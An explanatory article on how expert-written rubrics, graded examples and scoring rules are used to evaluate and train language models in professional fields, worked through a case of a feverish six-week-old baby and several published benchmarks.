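# Defining correct model outputs in a professional field with expert rubrics and annotated corrections

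## What it takes to define a correct answer in a profession

Expert rubrics and annotated corrections record professional judgement so that developers can use it to evaluate or train a language model. A rubric is a written set of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to judge an output. Each criterion states one requirement, and a grader's decision on one criterion for one output is called a verdict. In an annotated correction, an expert changes an output, marks the error and gives the reason for the change. Developers use both methods in medicine, law, finance and translation, where there is no list of right answers and the standard has to come from people who do the work. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes one large use, in which the company tests its models on realistic health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. These rubrics cover accuracy,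 completeness and whether a reply sends people to urgent care when it should.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they turn a teacher's implicit sense of quality into criteria that another marker can apply. Educators distinguish holistic marking, which gives one grade for the whole piece, from analytic marking, which grades the parts. Medical schools use both. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments* describes one school that awards a point for each component of an exam answer, up to four, and another that places the whole answer in one of three bands on a six-point scale. Most rubrics for language models are more fine-grained than either, with each criterion reduced to a yes-or-no question.

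Graders judge text that a language model writes in response to a prompt. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from everything before it, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on every run. A verdict applies to only one answer, so assessing a model requires grading many. In *JudgmentBench*, a comparison of ways to grade legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model write 50 answers to each task at each of three quality levels, so that a single lucky or unlucky draw would not decide the result.

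### Why an answer key fails

In mathematics a program can compare the final number with the known one, and in software it can run the code against tests. A clinical reply can't be checked this way. It can be correct in many wordings, orders and levels of detail, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out, and it can mix true statements with false ones. More than one recommendation may also be acceptable. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency exactly in 116 of 150 responses to respiratory questions. Another 17 gave a level that the researchers had listed in advance as acceptable, but an answer key with one entry per case would have marked them wrong.

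A longer answer key helps less than one might hope, because people and machines are bad at listing every acceptable answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives evidence from school exercises, a far easier setting than a law office. Language models wrote fill-in-the-blank items and, for each one, a list of acceptable answers that was meant to be complete. Among the failures that an automatic evaluator attributed to a faulty key, 316 keys omitted an acceptable answer and 33 included a wrong one. The ratio is uncertain, because the same evaluator upheld only a quarter of its fail verdicts on such items when it ran again. Still, if it is hard to list every acceptable answer for a one-word blank, it is not feasible to do so for a ten-page memo.

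Checking only the conclusion doesn't work either. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a test that 182 legal and financial professionals built from the kinds of questions they meet in practice. On it, models of that year often reached the right conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A client who cannot follow how an analyst arrived at a valuation cannot rely on it, even if the figure is right. In litigation, who won is also an unreliable test of a brief. As Yang and colleagues argue, a strong brief can lose because the facts or the judge are against it, and a weak one can win because the law is plainly on its side.

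A definition of a correct answer also has to cover what the answer leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took real written consultations between doctors and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions, both for the harm of taking a wrong one and for the harm of omitting a right one. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the advice of the AI systems they tested. An imaginary adviser who recommended nothing would pass any check for false statements, but still risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

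Some omissions make a reply unsafe, however sound the rest of it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that the reference standard classed as emergencies. It directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. ChatGPT-5.5 did better on the respiratory questions, where it under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, but those cases were different, so the two rates don't show a trend.

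Finally, professions do not write down their whole standard. Lawyers can recognise strategic judgement or persuasive force in a draft but struggle to list what it consists of. This difficulty matters greatly when choosing between rubrics and whole-answer comparisons. Official guidance has the same gap. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, publishes a list of signs that put a feverish child at high risk. Most are concrete, such as a breathing rate above 60 a minute, but one is "appearing ill to a healthcare professional", which relies on the professional's own unwritten standard.

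### A six-week-old with a fever

A parent tells a chatbot that their six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. Five criteria apply to the reply, and two candidate replies meet different ones.

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Puts first that a doctor must see the baby today | 5 | not met | met |
| B. Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | met | not met |
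| C. Advises on feeding and fluids | 3 | met | not met |
| D. Names the signs that call for an ambulance | 1 | met | met |
| E. Uses words a worried parent can act on | 1 | met | met |

The points are made up for illustration, but the medical content follows published guidance. NICE places any child under three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher in the high-risk group. When a professional assesses such a child remotely, such as by phone, NICE recommends a face-to-face assessment within two hours, or emergency care at once if the illness looks immediately life-threatening. The NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children* uses the same threshold and advises parents to call 111 (the health service's advice line) or the GP surgery immediately. It gives the same advice to parents who only think their baby has a high temperature, so they don't need a thermometer reading before they call.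 *When to Call the Pediatrician*, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, also advises parents to call the doctor right away if a baby under three months has a temperature of 38.0°C.

Criterion A is more lenient than the two-hour rule. A reply at 9 a.m. that proposed a 6 p.m. appointment would meet it.

A fever at this age is urgent because a parent cannot see whether the cause is serious. It is much more likely to mean a serious infection than a fever in an older child, according to NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)*. That page's one exception, for babies vaccinated in the last 48 hours, does not apply in this case because those vaccines start at eight weeks. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Infant Fever*, doctors diagnose a urinary tract infection in more than 10% of feverish infants, while invasive infections such as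 meningitis are much rarer. Telling these apart takes laboratory tests. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *PEM Section Newsletter* (2026) summarises the academy's position that well-appearing babies of 29 to 60 days may not need a hospital bed if their urine, blood and inflammatory markers all come back low-risk. So the baby may well go home the same day, but only after seeing a doctor.

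Official guidance also supports the other criteria. For D, the NHS page lists a rash that does not fade under a glass, difficulty breathing, and a baby being drowsy and hard to wake. Its advice that parents keep breastfeeding as normal supports C.

Criterion B is the difficult one because guidance differs between countries. NICE advises professionals against routine rectal readings in children up to five and recommends, among other methods, an electronic thermometer in the armpit. The American academy recommends a rectal reading, according to the emergency physicians' summary. An answer key based on NICE guidance would therefore mark a good answer based on the American guidance wrong. Akyürek and colleagues met the same problem in law and finance, and encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction in the question.

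Official standards can also become outdated. The threshold in the NICE guideline dates from 2013, and the latest change in NICE's update log, from November 2025, only repaired links. The American guideline, *Evaluation and Management of Well-Appearing Febrile Infants 8 to 60 Days Old* by Pantell, Roberts and Adams (2021), carries a notice that the academy's guidelines expire after five years unless the academy reaffirms, revises or retires them. Anyone who cites it in a rubric at the end of 2026 should check its status.

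### What an expert can hand over

A paediatrician who reads Answer 1 knows at once that something is badly wrong with it. The five common ways to record that knowledge preserve very different amounts of it.

| Form | What the paediatrician might record | What stays unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | Answer 1 gets 3 out of 10 | Which fault cost the points |
| Preference | Answer 2 is better than Answer 1 | Why, and by how much |
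| Rubric verdicts | A not met; B, C, D and E met | Anything that no criterion covers |
| Rewritten answer | A new reply that opens by sending the baby to a doctor | Which changes were essential and which were taste |
| Annotated correction | The same opening, inserted at the marked gap, with the reason: signs at home cannot rule out a serious infection | How the reply ranks against others |

A holistic score requires the least writing. According to *MaReS (Magdeburg Reflective Writing Scoring Rubric for Feedback)*, educators favour it for large-scale assessment because they consider it cheap and easy to handle, but use analytic marking when the student needs to know what to work on. A language model's developer also needs to know what to fix. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *HelpSteer3* that a low mark for factual correctness may not show where the mistakes are, especially in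 a response of thousands of words.

Lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one output against a rubric, and the same lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two outputs, when timed on each task. Yang and colleagues value the time of their law-firm volunteers at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers from a data company at $125. At those rates, a typical rubric score costs about $79 from a volunteer or $10 from a data-company lawyer, and a typical comparison costs about $32 or $4.

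Those figures slightly understate the time both methods take. The 4.73 minutes exclude writing the rubrics, which already existed. Akyürek and colleagues needed 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, between 10 and 30 per task, and a second expert reviewed each task. The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of outputs, since three outputs make three pairs but ten make 45. Judging all 45 at the lawyers' pace would take about 86 minutes, against 47 for ten rubric scores, though experts don't have to judge every pair. A rubric also applies to new outputs, whereas a preference covers only the two answers the expert saw.

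Experts do the most work when they rewrite or correct responses. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators per task to write 50 to 250 words of feedback on each response. A separate pool of people then edited responses to follow that feedback and summarised their changes. The team left out responses that most annotators had found perfectly helpful, because they had nothing to fix, and those most had found not helpful, because they needed to be written afresh. Most of these annotators were not practising professionals, and a paragraph of feedback from a hospital consultant would cost more. It is harder to determine whether the stated reasons teach a model enough to justify that cost.

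### How a judgement reaches the model

Experts cannot read every output, so developers usually use a machine grader, a language model that applies a rubric or compares outputs in place of a person. For example, the prompt template in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contains a client's question and two chatbots' replies. The grader is instructed to act as an impartial judge, briefly summarize its reasoning, and then give the letter of the better reply. With a rubric, the prompt instead contains the question, one reply and the criteria. The grader returns "met" or "not met" for each criterion, and ordinary code calculates the score. Like the model under test, the grader is a language model, so its output can be wrong or differ on a second run.

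Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader gives each one a number, the reward. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that set its token probabilities, so that the token choices in high-reward answers become more likely and those in low-reward answers less likely. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, training adjusts the parameters to raise the average of r(x, y) over the answers the model writes. Rubric verdicts can supply r directly, as a total of points. Preferences commonly go through a reward model, a second model trained on many expert choices to predict the next one and express its prediction as a number. Either way, the training software receives only the number. If that number were the plain sum of points in the fever case, Answer 1 would score 8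 and Answer 2 would score 7, so training would push the model towards the answer that leaves out the doctor.

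## Writing criteria and choosing graded examples

Writing the five criteria for the feverish baby took judgment, even though they look obvious once written. Someone had to decide that the criterion about the doctor matters more than the one about the thermometer, that five criteria were enough, and how many points each was worth. Another paediatrician might have decided differently. Teams that write thousands of rubrics follow a fairly settled routine. They collect real tasks, draft criteria, split the compound ones, set weights and penalties, and then ask other experts for objections.

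### Rubric types

Chen and colleagues call a rubric of yes-or-no questions atomic because it divides quality more finely than a holistic or analytic one. On an analytic scale, the fever reply might get 4 out of 5 for safety, but each grader has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. With yes-or-no questions, the expert sets the threshold once, in advance, but graders can't record degrees between yes and no.

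Experts can write criteria for a single case or for every case of a kind. Criterion E in the fever rubric (words a worried parent can act on) would suit almost any parent's question. Criterion A (a doctor must see the baby today) fits a six-week-old but would be overcautious for most feverish eight-year-olds. Shared criteria take less work to write, but they have to be general, so graders fill in the details themselves. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from emergency medicine, where raters who applied one fixed questionnaire to all clinical notes showed almost no agreement.

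Many teams combine shared and task-specific criteria. Shah and colleagues let clinicians write a rubric for each patient encounter, but every rubric must check that the note is complete and that it doesn't repeat what the chart already contains. In PRBench, the law and finance test, Akyürek and colleagues keep the criteria specific to each task but tag each one with a shared category, such as "handling uncertainty". This lets them compare models by category across tasks that share no criteria.

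### From a real task to a checkable criterion

The choice of tasks already shapes the standard. Akyürek and colleagues discouraged exam-style questions. For *ProfBench*, a test in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked for tasks that an expert would give a junior colleague, expecting a report of several pages. For *XpertBench*, which covers seven fields including law and education, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) took at most three tasks from each expert, then kept those that were typical of the profession, hard for current models and possible to grade objectively.

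That last filter tends to remove tasks on which good practitioners legitimately differ, before anyone writes criteria for them. The remaining tasks therefore make the profession look more settled than it is.

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts five rules for drafting criteria. Each criterion must be correct, cover exactly one thing, be true or false in a way most readers would agree on, and contain everything a grader needs to apply it. Together, the criteria must cover a perfect answer without counting any fault twice. In an example from a prompt in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), the criterion should require the answer to cite creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, because an answer could "mention the creatinine value" and get it wrong. ProfBench's chemistry criteria also give a tolerance, as in a pH of 9.05 plus or minus 0.05.

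This approach doesn't work for everything. One ProfBench criterion reads "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", and two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a memo does that.

Suppose the paediatrician's first draft of a criterion for the fever case is "conveys appropriate urgency". Graders might disagree about whether "keep a close eye on her" meets it. A checkable version is "tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today". Graders will mostly agree on how to apply this version, but it misjudges some replies. A reply that says only "call 111 now" follows NHS advice but fails because it doesn't mention a doctor, so the expert has to add that alternative. A reply passes even if it mentions the doctor so flatly that the parent shrugs it off, or if it says "today" when the baby is struggling to breathe and needs help immediately. A grader who already knew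 what the paediatrician meant by "appropriate urgency" could have judged all these replies correctly using the first draft.

Criterion A in the fever rubric also breaks the rule that each criterion should test one thing. It requires the reply to send the baby to a doctor today and to put that advice first. Splitting it into two criteria would distinguish a reply that doesn't recommend a doctor until its sixth paragraph from one that never mentions a doctor. But the second criterion applies only when the first is met, and a flat list of yes-or-no questions can't record that dependency.

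Experts sometimes bundle requirements on purpose, perhaps for this reason. One sample PRBench task is to explain how a bank can keep enough easily sold assets through a market shock. One criterion, worth the maximum of 10 points, requires the answer to give all four steps that should follow an early warning. An answer with three of them gets zero, just like an answer with none. This criterion breaks the team's own rule, but it is defensible if the plan fails unless all four steps are taken.

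Experts also have to decide whether to look at any model outputs before they write criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) forbid this so that nobody tailors the standard to a particular answer. Shah and colleagues instead have their clinicians compare three to five notes on the same encounter and choose the best and the worst before writing the criteria. Looking at outputs first reveals faults that nobody would have thought to rule out, and graders tend to change their criteria as they see more outputs anyway.

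### Weights, penalties and review

People are bad at choosing a number between 1 and 10 from nothing. Akyürek and colleagues therefore had experts choose a description first and a number afterwards:

| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 | Without it the answer fails |
| Important | 4 to 7 | Makes the answer materially better |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 | Nice to have |
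| Slightly detrimental | -1 to -3 | A minor flaw or tangent |
| Detrimental | -4 to -7 | A significant error in a still valid answer |
| Critically detrimental | -8 to -10 | Makes the answer invalid or harmful |

The fever rubric seems to give criterion A too little weight on this scale. It assigns 5 points, the weight for a desirable criterion, even though a reply that doesn't meet criterion A fails. If criterion A were worth 8 points or more, Answer 2 would score higher than Answer 1 even if the points were simply added up. XpertBench similarly labels each criterion with a word (essential, important or optional) and a number from 1 to 10. In ProfBench, experts marked about a quarter of the criteria as critical and half as major.

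Penalties need careful wording. The rubric designer can subtract points when a reply contains something bad, such as advice to wait and see whether the fever passes, or add points when the bad thing is absent. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* uses the second form for safety-critical decisions, with a criterion that checks that a dangerous recommendation is absent. An empty reply would earn those points. PRBench avoids this problem because every criterion checks for the presence of something, good or bad. Neither form of penalty catches Answer 1, which gives no bad advice about the doctor because it doesn't mention one. Only a positive criterion can detect that omission.

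Other experts then review the draft criteria and find many problems. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage, even though the writers had passed a test of their expertise and had to justify each criterion. In PRBench, a second expert edited each task, and independent experts then reviewed every criterion and agreed with 93.9% of them. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 19,356 criteria would still be in dispute. The final review also covered only the listed criteria, so it did not check whether any were missing, and in medicine omissions cause most of the severe harm.

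Teams handle disagreements over rubrics in different ways. For RubricBench, two annotators write separate rubrics for the same task, and a senior reviewer merges them, keeping only what both support. This removes personal quirks, but also any valid requirement that only one annotator noticed. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, physicians mark missing criteria and wrong weights in a rubric and send it back until they have no more changes. Shah and colleagues have two clinicians write independent rubrics for each encounter and keep both in use, without resolving the differences.

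The four sets with the most detailed accounts compare as follows.

| Built by | Field | Experts | Tasks | Criteria per task | Who writes the first draft | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues (PRBench) | Law, finance | 182 | 1,100 | 10 to 30 | An expert | A second expert edits, an independent one votes |
| Wang, Jung and colleagues (ProfBench) | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | 38 | 80 | 15 to 59 | An expert, with language models banned | A reviewer approves every stage |
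| Liu and colleagues (XpertBench) | Seven fields | Over 1,000 | 1,346 | Mostly 15 to 40 | A language model | Experts rewrite, another expert reviews, senior experts spot-check about 30% |
| Shah and colleagues | Clinical notes | 20 | 823 | 1 to 15 | A clinician, sometimes from a pre-filled draft | The rubric must reproduce its writer's ranking |

Each ProfBench task took an expert 10 to 20 hours, or 800 to 1,600 hours for 80 tasks, not counting the reviewers' time.

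For OpenAI's original HealthBench in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to Chen and colleagues. Its successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), tests the work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. The team started with 15,079 candidate examples and raised the share that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models by a factor of about 3.5. In roughly a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail.

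Such selection makes the scores hard to read as a general measure of competence, and they also become outdated quickly. In October 2025, the best model on ProfBench, GPT-5, scored 65.9%. In November 2025, the best scores on PRBench's hard subsets were 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led on 245 XpertBench tasks with 66.2%. Differences between these scores reflect the tasks and weights at least as much as the models. HealthBench Professional does allow a comparison with humans, because OpenAI also collected answers from specialist-matched physicians with unlimited time and web access. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored these physicians on rubrics that OpenAI had commissioned.

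### Graded examples

However carefully an expert words a criterion, some replies will fall close to the line. A graded example, an output with an expert's score attached, shows where the line is. For a holistic score it does nearly all the work, since "6 out of 10" means nothing until a grader has seen a 6. For a yes-or-no criterion, the useful examples are the near misses. Here is an invented set for "tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today", with the advice line now allowed as an alternative:

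| Wording in the reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Ring the surgery now and ask them to see her today" | Met | Names who and when |
| "Call 111 now" | Met | The advice line is an accepted route to a doctor |
| "Seek prompt medical advice" | Not met | A parent could take "prompt" to mean this week |
| "See a doctor if she is still hot tomorrow" | Not met | Makes the visit depend on waiting |

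The reasons matter as much as the verdicts, because a grader who saw only the verdicts might conclude from the first two rows that they depend on the word "now".

Before grading real outputs, human graders calibrate by marking a practice set, comparing their verdicts with the experts' and discussing the differences. In a similar process, XpertBench's recruits did a trial task under the real instructions, and a senior expert reviewed it and could send it back or reject it.

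Liu and colleagues use graded examples to calibrate their machine grader too, in a method they call ShotJudge. For each task, experts read GPT-5's answer without knowing where it came from, gave a yes or no on every criterion and wrote down why. Senior experts checked those verdicts. The machine grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then received the task, the rubric and GPT-5's answer with the experts' verdicts and reasons, and graded another model's answer to the same task. When it ranked answers, its agreement with experts exceeded its disagreement by 52 percentage points. If there were no ties, that is 76% agreement and 24% disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that the grader did clearly better with the example than without one.

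With only one example per task, though, the grader sees each criterion either met or missed, never both. It may also reward answers for resembling GPT-5's where that answer did well, even when a different approach would have been just as good. Any mistake in the experts' verdicts carries over to every model graded on that task, which is presumably why Liu and colleagues paid for a second round of checking. Because of the expense, experts graded examples for only 245 of the 1,346 tasks, and these form the tested set.

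Examples can also test the rubric. In the study by Shah and colleagues, a clinician picked the best and worst notes and wrote a rubric, which a machine grader then used to score both notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. This is a good test of whether a rubric captures its writer's opinion, but it tests fine distinctions only weakly because the best and worst notes often differ greatly in quality. When the notes were close, clinicians struggled to separate the scores, and one complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

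### Can a model write the rubric?

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers would like a model to write the criteria as well. Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of expert and model criteria in a professional setting. They tested Hyperscribe, which listens to a consultation and updates the patient's record. Each of seven versions produced ten notes for each of the 823 encounters. A machine grader scored every note with two clinicians' rubrics and with a third written by OpenAI's o3 from the same transcript and patient history.

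Each rubric thus ranks the ten notes, and Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is the number of pairs of notes that both rubrics put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so without ties a tau of 0.55 means that the rubrics agree on about 35 pairs, and 0.39 means about 31.

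| Version of the system | Two clinicians' rubrics | Clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Section-based detection | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer underlying models | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Model switching to cut costs | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The figures are medians over the encounters. For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics matched each other better than they matched the model's. For the last three, they matched the model's at least as well as they matched each other. The model's rubrics cost $0.02 each, compared with about $29.50 for a clinician's.

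The gap narrowed mostly because clinicians agreed less with each other. Averaged over the versions in each group, agreement between clinicians fell from about 0.53 to 0.41, which accounts for about two thirds of the change, while agreement between clinician and model rose from 0.38 to 0.44. Shah and colleagues convincingly attribute the fall to better notes, whose median scores rose from 84% to 95%, because it is hard to rank ten notes that are all good. They attribute the rise to better model-written rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric for each of the 823 encounters, so the same rubrics must have been used for all seven versions while the notes changed. Perhaps the clinicians had written their criteria to catch faults that no longer appeared in the later notes.

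The study has other limits, some of which Shah and colleagues point out. Two rubrics can produce the same ranking while rewarding different things. The rubrics measured how faithfully a note recorded the consultation, not the quality of the care. The company that makes Hyperscribe paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

RubricBench, by contrast, found that machine judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They favoured pairs that would fool a careless judge, for instance because the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. They then held each judge fixed and changed only the rubric. Judges without a rubric mostly scored between 40% and 47%, which is below chance because of how the team chose the pairs.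 Judges designed to write and apply their own rubric reached about 58%, and letting the models do more work on their rubrics brought little further gain.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to unstated requirements. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies avoiding jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest. Models checked explicit instructions well but often omitted these implied criteria. Most of the tasks were chat, coding and science questions, so the gap may be a different size in a hospital or a law firm. *RubricRAG* (2026) provides limited evidence from medicine by comparing generated rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. The generated rubrics captured the general intent but missed the detailed, clinically grounded criteria. They were closer to the physicians' rubrics when the model was first given rubrics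 for similar questions. This closeness is an imperfect measure of quality, since a good rubric can differ from a physician's.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model can write a decent rubric when the material it is given contains the standard, but has a harder time when the standard has to come from an expert. o3 had the transcript and the chart, which contain most of what a faithful clinical note should include, whereas a worried parent's question doesn't contain what the parent needs to hear. Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest, so the gap may have narrowed since.

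Many teams let a model draft the criteria and an expert correct them. XpertBench and MedRealMM both do this. In MedRealMM the model starts from a real physician's reply, though graders don't treat that reply as the right answer. Drafting with a model saves time, but experts must then notice what a fluent draft leaves out, which is harder than spotting what it gets wrong. Even the "clinician-written" rubrics of Shah and colleagues could begin from a pre-filled version. Of the large sets, ProfBench relies least on model drafts, and it has 80 tasks.

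### Opinion or published guidance

One objection to both expert-written and model-written rubrics is that they rely on individual opinion, which medicine has spent decades replacing with systematic reviews and guidelines. A rubric written by whichever physicians a company recruited can make their habits, or their country's, the standard for everybody. On this view, criteria should come from published guidance, so that anyone can trace a criterion to its evidence and update it when the evidence changes.

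Some teams take their criteria from published sources. Chen and colleagues describe a legal project that turned the structure of court judgments into a hierarchy of checks. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests systems that search the medical literature, takes its criteria from Cochrane reviews, systematic summaries of the evidence on a medical question. Using published sources doesn't remove individual judgment, however. Its author drafted the rubrics from the reviews, and physicians haven't finished checking them. A stated limitation of the benchmark is that a score measures agreement with Cochrane's conclusions, not clinical safety.

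Someone with clinical judgement has to turn a guideline into grading criteria. NICE's guideline covers how soon a professional should see a feverish baby, but not whether a chatbot's reply must put that before the feeding advice, or how many points the order is worth. Guidelines also conflict between countries and go out of date, as the fever case showed. Even applying them can take clinical judgement, since one of NICE's own warning signs is that the child appears ill to a professional.

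So the objection justifies requiring experts to cite guidance where it exists, but not doing without experts. ProfBench already requires a written justification for every criterion, and the citation could naturally go there. Where guidelines disagree, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* has a sensible rule that the criterion for a debatable claim should test the reasoning rather than one particular conclusion. For the thermometer, the criterion could require the reply to explain a method that a recognised paediatric guideline recommends at this age, so that both the British armpit reading and the American rectal reading pass.

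## Turning verdicts on criteria into one score

After a grader marks each criterion as met or not met, the team must choose a rule for combining the verdicts into one score. Most teams use a weighted sum and spend far less effort choosing this rule than wording the criteria.

### The weighted sum

Suppose a rubric has $m$ criteria. Criterion $i$ carries $w_i$ points, which are positive if it describes something the answer should contain and negative if it describes something the answer should avoid. The verdict $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that thing in the answer and 0 otherwise. The usual score is

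$$S = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The numerator adds the points for every criterion the grader marked as met, including penalties. The denominator adds all the positive points in the rubric, so an answer that does everything right and nothing wrong scores 1. Clipping raises any negative result to 0. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rubrics as Rewards* that dividing makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights.

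The fever rubric has 13 positive points. Answer 1 meets B, C, D and E and scores 8/13, or 0.62. Answer 2 meets A, D and E and scores 7/13, or 0.54. Dividing by 13 doesn't change the order of the totals, so Answer 1 still scores higher even though it leaves out the doctor.

Suppose the paediatrician adds a penalty of 5 points for telling the parent to wait and see. If Answer 1 also gave that advice, it would drop to 3/13, or 0.23. The rubric could instead award 5 points for leaving that advice out, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with HealthBench's penalties, which would raise the denominator to 18. Answer 1 as originally written would then score 0.72, Answer 2 would score 0.67 and an empty reply would score 0.28. Apart from the effects of clipping, both methods rank answers to the same question in the same order, but their averages can't be compared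 with each other.

Teams also clip scores at different stages, even on the same test. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of every answer. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets individual answers score below zero and clips only the final average. If a model scores 0.8 on one conversation and -0.4 on another, the first method raises the -0.4 to 0, so a harmful answer scores the same as a useless one, and the model averages 0.4. The second method gives it 0.2.

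### Compensation

Answer 1 wins because the 6 points for the thermometer and feeding advice outweigh the 5 points for the doctor. This is compensation, in which points from easy criteria make up for a missed critical one.

Raising criterion A to 8 points, as PRBench's scale implies, fixes this case. This works in general only if a critical criterion is worth more than all the other criteria an answer could meet instead, which is easy to arrange with five criteria but very hard with thirty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total, of which listing the urgent warning signs earns 10. An answer that omits only those signs still scores 96%.

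*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses this calculation to check the rubric itself, by measuring how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. For the fever rubric, it keeps 62%, the same as Answer 1's score.

Overlapping criteria make compensation worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that when two criteria describe the same property, a response earns credit for it twice. If the fever rubric had separate criteria for feeding and for fluids, one sentence about breastfeeding could earn the points for both.

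### Grouping criteria that belong together

Another remedy is to award points only for complete groups of criteria. Suppose an answer earns 7 points only if it meets all of A, D and E (the doctor, the ambulance signs and the plain words), and 6 points only if it meets both B and C. Answer 1 gets no points for the first group and falls to 6/13. Answer 2 gets all 7 and stays at 7/13, so it now correctly ranks above Answer 1.

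Grouping has a price. Consider a third reply that meets everything except E, because it calls paracetamol "an antipyretic".

| Rule | Answer 1 (misses A) | Answer 2 (misses B and C) | Answer 3 (misses only E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Weighted sum, A worth 8 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Two groups | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Answer 3 loses seven points for one piece of jargon, which gives it the same score as the reply that left out the doctor. A single wrong verdict from the grader has the same effect. On this small rubric, raising the weight of A works better than grouping. If the criteria are grouped anyway, E is better left out of the first group.

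Grouping is attractive because it changes the incentives in training. Under the sum, getting better at criterion E raises a model's expected score by the same amount however badly it does on A. In a group, that gain depends on how often the model meets the other criteria. If it meets A one time in ten and D nine times in ten, and the criteria are independent, getting better at E adds 7/13 × 0.1 × 0.9, about 0.05 per unit of probability, instead of 1/13, about 0.08. Getting better at A adds more than it does under the sum, provided the model usually meets D and E.

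*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which applies this idea to long checklists. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, and the grader gives one verdict per group.

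The 32 criteria for the car accident become four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it omits the advice not to eat or drink, even if it sends the patient straight to hospital. The points for the groups are still added together, so an answer that fails the emergency group can get 75% of the total score.

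### What a model learns from the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect of the weighted sum in training by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with such checklists. It compares a version trained on the weighted sum with one trained on ProRubric, using the same questions and settings and three runs of each.

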